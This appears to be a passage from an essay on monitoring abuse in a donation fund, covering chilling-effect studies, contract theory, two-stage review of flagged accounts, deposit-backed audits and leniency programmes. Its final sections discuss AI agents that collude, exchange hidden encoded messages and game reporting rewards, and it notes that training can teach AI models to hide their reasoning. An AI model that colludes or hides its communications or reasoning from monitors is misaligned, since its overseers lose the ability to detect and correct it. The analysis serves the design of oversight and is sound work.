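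A recent experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though it measured comfort rather than behaviour. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, contacted 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks, and randomly chose when to show each of them an account of digital surveillance. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online just after reading one. But those who saw more accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer. Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies that found little or no effect, and Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2025) describe measured chilling effects as "often small".

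Whoever collects private evidence may abuse it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases over ten years in which people deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. One man ran searches on six of his former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. A fund that never collects donors' messages can't leak them, and its staff can't read them out of curiosity.

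Someone who favours reading intentions could fairly reply that Penney's readers had reason to fear a log of the pages they opened, which is a record of actions. Chilling effects are therefore a reason to collect less data of every kind, and they don't show that a monitor should stop at actions. But messages and interviews usually reveal more than a list of pages. Technical safeguards may not reduce chilling effects much, because people react to what they believe about a monitor, and few will study how it works.

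### The case for reading intentions

A monitor that sees only actions can't detect a plan until somebody acts on it, though the plan may appear in messages weeks earlier. The delay matters most when the harm is quick or irreversible, like the theft of a company's entire customer database.

Evidence of intention can also protect people who make mistakes. A hospital clerk who opens a record by clicking on the wrong name leaves the same log entry as one who opens it to spy on a neighbour. If 95 of every 100 such entries record mistakes, almost everyone who receives a fixed penalty will have meant no harm, and a penalty light enough to be fair to them won't deter the spies.

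Finally, some conduct is harmful only because of its aim. A man who photographs a bank's doors and notes when the guards change may be planning a robbery or writing a novel. Criminal law can punish people for attempting a crime or agreeing to commit one even if they have not yet hurt anyone, but it usually requires some step beyond thinking about the crime.

Intentions are poor predictors of actions, even when a monitor reads them perfectly. Suppose 1,000 employees write to friends that they would love to wreck the company's computers, and one of them eventually tries. If a monitor correctly identifies all 1,000 wishes, the company has to investigate 999 people who never try. Monitoring also encourages people to stop writing their plans down, much as training can teach AI models to hide their reasoning.

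Recognizing an accident doesn't necessarily require surveillance either. The hospital can start from the log and let the clerk explain what she did, using whatever private evidence she chooses to show. Only people already under suspicion then lose any privacy. But once most innocent people hand over their messages, anyone who refuses looks guilty, so the choice becomes less voluntary than it appears.

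### What a contract can use

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment, where an employer can't see how hard someone works. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) showed that any additional information about what a worker did, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) calls this the informativeness principle. A new signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about the worker's conduct that the employer's existing evidence does not.

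Suppose a courier can be diligent or lazy, and the employer knows only whether a parcel arrived late.

| | Late if diligent | Late if lazy | Lazy ÷ diligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads clear | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Main road closed | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |

Lateness on a clear day is strong evidence of laziness, while lateness on the other days is almost no evidence. A traffic report is therefore valuable, even though the courier has no control over the traffic. In Holmström's model with two levels of effort, the best pay for each observation satisfies

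1/u′(pay) = λ + μ(1 − f_L/f_H)

Here f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the observation under low and high effort, u′ is how much the worker values one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. People value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so the left side rises with pay. The ratio f_L/f_H is the last column of the table. A courier who is late on a clear day should therefore lose much more than one who met a closed road. The traffic report makes the treatment of accidents fairer without revealing anything about the courier's thoughts.

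The principle also identifies evidence that isn't worth collecting. In Holmström's example, a householder can take precautions that make burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer can then learn about the precautions only from whether a burglary occurs, so it should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest of the loss, however large.

The model doesn't establish that a monitor should see everything informative, because it doesn't account for the harm of losing privacy. It also concerns people's actions, not their intentions, and assumes that the employer can adjust pay in response to each signal. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may have no value when the employer can't do this. For example, if a fund has already refused a project all its matching money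 and has no other penalty, further proof of guilt won't change the project's punishment.

Rewarding a signal can also make people neglect everything else. Holmström cites Wells Fargo, where sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Public recognition has a related drawback. Ali and Bénabou (2020) find in *Image versus Information* that making individual behaviour visible reduces free riding but makes that behaviour reveal less about what people value. If a fund publishes its donors' names, more people may give, but some will support whatever looks good.

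### When watching makes an expert conform

Seeing more can even leave an employer worse off. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) considers experts who care about their reputation and whose pay can't depend on results. It distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its consequences. The following story uses the numbers from the paper's example.

A landowner has a north field and a south field, and exactly one of them has water under it, with equal probability. She hires a geologist to choose where to drill. Half of all geologists are good and half are bad, and the geologist doesn't know which kind he is. A bad geologist's survey is a coin toss. A good geologist's survey always points north if the water is in the north, but is also a coin toss if it is in the south.

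Suppose the landowner learns only whether the well produced water. A geologist who follows his survey succeeds with probability 3/4 if he is good and 1/2 if he is bad, or 5/8 on average. The landowner then believes the geologist is good with probability 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for a failure, which seems to be a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) The geologist wants to look good, so he follows his survey, which gives him the best chance of finding water.

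Now suppose she also sees where he drilled. If she expects him to follow his survey, she will judge him as follows.

| Where he drilled | Where the water was | Probability that he is good |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | 2/3 |
| North | South | 1/2 |
| South | North | 0 |
| South | South | 1/2 |

When a geologist's survey points south, the water is in the south with probability 2/3, so he should drill there. But if he does, the average probability that the landowner will assign to his being good is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0, or 1/3. If he drills north, the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 5/9. He therefore drills north, which never makes him look worse than drilling south and makes him look much better if the water is there.

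The landowner can work this out too, so she stops treating a well in the north as a sign of ability. The only outcome left is that geologists ignore their surveys, for example by always drilling north. The chance of water then falls from 5/8 to 1/2, and she learns nothing about which geologists are good. She would do better to promise not to look at where the geologist drills, but that promise is hard to keep because once he has drilled, she would always benefit from knowing where.

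This result depends on the good geologist's accuracy varying so much with where the water is. If his survey were right at least 75% of the time when the water was in the south, instead of 50%, geologists would follow their surveys even when watched, and the landowner would gain from watching. Prat also shows that openness about actions is safer when people can see the consequences, because fear of failure discourages conformity. He notes that Sweden, which has a strong freedom of information law, doesn't release documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

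Holmström's and Prat's results are compatible because Holmström's employer fixes in advance how pay will depend on everything she sees, while Prat's landowner can only form an opinion afterwards. A fund that pays by a published formula is more like Holmström's employer, and a manager who decides whom to promote is more like Prat's landowner. Reading the geologist's notes wouldn't necessarily help the landowner either, since the geologist could write them to favour the north.

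### Reading private evidence only after a flag

A fund can vary its level of access by account, monitoring everyone's actions but examining private evidence only for accounts that look suspicious.

In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, the monitor flagged 90 of the 100 abusive accounts and 198 honest ones. Suppose investigators now read private evidence for those 288 accounts, again with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. They confirm 81 of the 90 abusers and wrongly confirm about 4 of the 198 honest users. About 95% of the final flags are right, compared with 31% after the first stage. Investigators do not read the private messages of the other 9,712 accounts.

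The 10 abusers who looked innocent at the first stage are never examined. To look for them, investigators would have to read the private evidence of all 9,712 remaining accounts. They could expect to find nine more abusers, but they would read the messages of 9,702 honest people and wrongly flag 194 of them.

These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors, so that an honest account that looks suspicious in the log is no more likely than other honest accounts to look suspicious in its messages. This is often false. For example, a family that donates together from one computer will probably also have messages about donating together. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of the honest accounts it examined, there would be 40 wrong flags instead of 4, and only 67% of the final flags would be right. The 10 missed abusers are also likely to be the most careful ones.

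The fund could check some unflagged accounts at random to see what the first stage misses, but this works poorly when abuse is rare. A random sample of 500 of the 9,712 accounts would contain about 0.5 abusers on average. The fund should also set the threshold for the second stage in advance, because otherwise investigators can keep lowering it until they are reading nearly everyone's messages.

### Audits backed by deposits

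Random checks can deter abuse even if they rarely find it, provided that those caught have something to lose. Suppose each participant leaves a deposit s with the fund, and an abuser gains g if she escapes detection. If the fund detects her, she gets no gain and forfeits the deposit. With detection probability p, her expected profit is

(1 − p)g − ps

This is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + s)

If the gain is 10 dollars and the deposit is 40, the fund has to detect abuse 20% of the time. If an abuser keeps the gain even when caught, the required rate rises to 25%, which is the gain divided by the deposit (g/s).

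An audit can also miss abuse. If audits catch 90% of the abusers they examine, the fund must audit about 22% of participants to detect 20% of abusers. If audits also wrongly flag 2% of the honest people they examine, about 44 of the 9,900 honest participants will lose 40 dollars by mistake. A deposit of 190 dollars would reduce the required detection probability to 5%, but each mistake would cost an honest person more, and fewer people could afford to take part. The fund shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, since it would profit from finding people guilty.

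The owner with 25 accounts gains 2,400 dollars and risks 25 deposits of 40 dollars, or 1,000 dollars. Deterring her requires a detection probability of 2,400/3,400, or 71%. If the fund audits each account with probability 5%, it will pick at least one of hers 72% of the time. That is enough if one audit reliably exposes the whole group. An audit might do this without any evidence about motives by requiring the account's holder to appear in person.

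The calculation assumes that abusers want money and weigh the risks correctly. A deposit that deters someone from stealing 10 dollars won't deter a spy agency from planting a backdoor. For gains that large, it is better to limit the harm any one participant can do.

### Evidence from insiders

The people who make a secret agreement are also witnesses to it. Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first member of a cartel who confesses and brings evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of European truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Members that cooperated after MAN received smaller reductions.

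The same arithmetic explains why members confess. Suppose a firm that stays silent will make another 30 million euros if nobody confesses, but will pay 100 million if another member does. If it confesses first, it gets neither the profit nor the fine. The firm therefore does better by confessing once it thinks the chance of another member confessing exceeds 30/(30 + 100), or 23%. Each firm also knows that its partners are making this calculation, which makes an early confession more attractive.

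Whistleblowers may have taken no part in the wrongdoing they report. Since 2019, EU law has required member states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and give them safe channels for reporting. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence from American financial regulation that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

Insiders can supply evidence of an agreement without general surveillance. If one of the project owner's 25 bribed friends forwards her offer, the fund sees only that conversation. Larger rings are more likely to be exposed this way. If each of the 25 friends independently has a 3% chance of reporting the offer, there is a 53% chance that at least one will. But rewards for reporting also attract false accusations, so the fund still has to check the reports. Insiders are no help against an owner who controls all 25 accounts alone,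 or against two petrol stations that keep prices high without ever discussing them.

Idowu and colleagues consider how leniency might work for AI agents, but they don't test it. A platform could give immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive scheme, or pay agents that report others. They also describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing software. The first seller to cut its price below the collusive level would receive a guaranteed income if its competitors punished it by cutting their own prices. If the guarantee is credible, sellers should abandon the high price immediately, and the guarantor would never have to pay.

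These schemes assume that an agent knows it is colluding and cares what happens to it later. Programs that learned by trial and error to set high prices may have no agreement to report. An owner can also copy, reset or slightly modify an agent, so penalizing that agent may have little effect. Colluding agents could take turns reporting each other to collect the rewards. Leniency should therefore be easier to apply to the companies that own the agents, which have money to lose and a lasting legal identity. A company could earn immunity by handing over its agents' logs, but it would first have to notice the collusion.

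An agent's confession may be hard to verify, since it might be a summary or a claim about probabilities. The secret key to the agents' hidden messages would be better evidence, because investigators could decode every message they have stored with it. If a short key turns months of small talk into a consistent plan, the agent very probably didn't make it up. A key as long as the messages would be much weaker evidence, because an agent could invent one that decoded them into almost any text.
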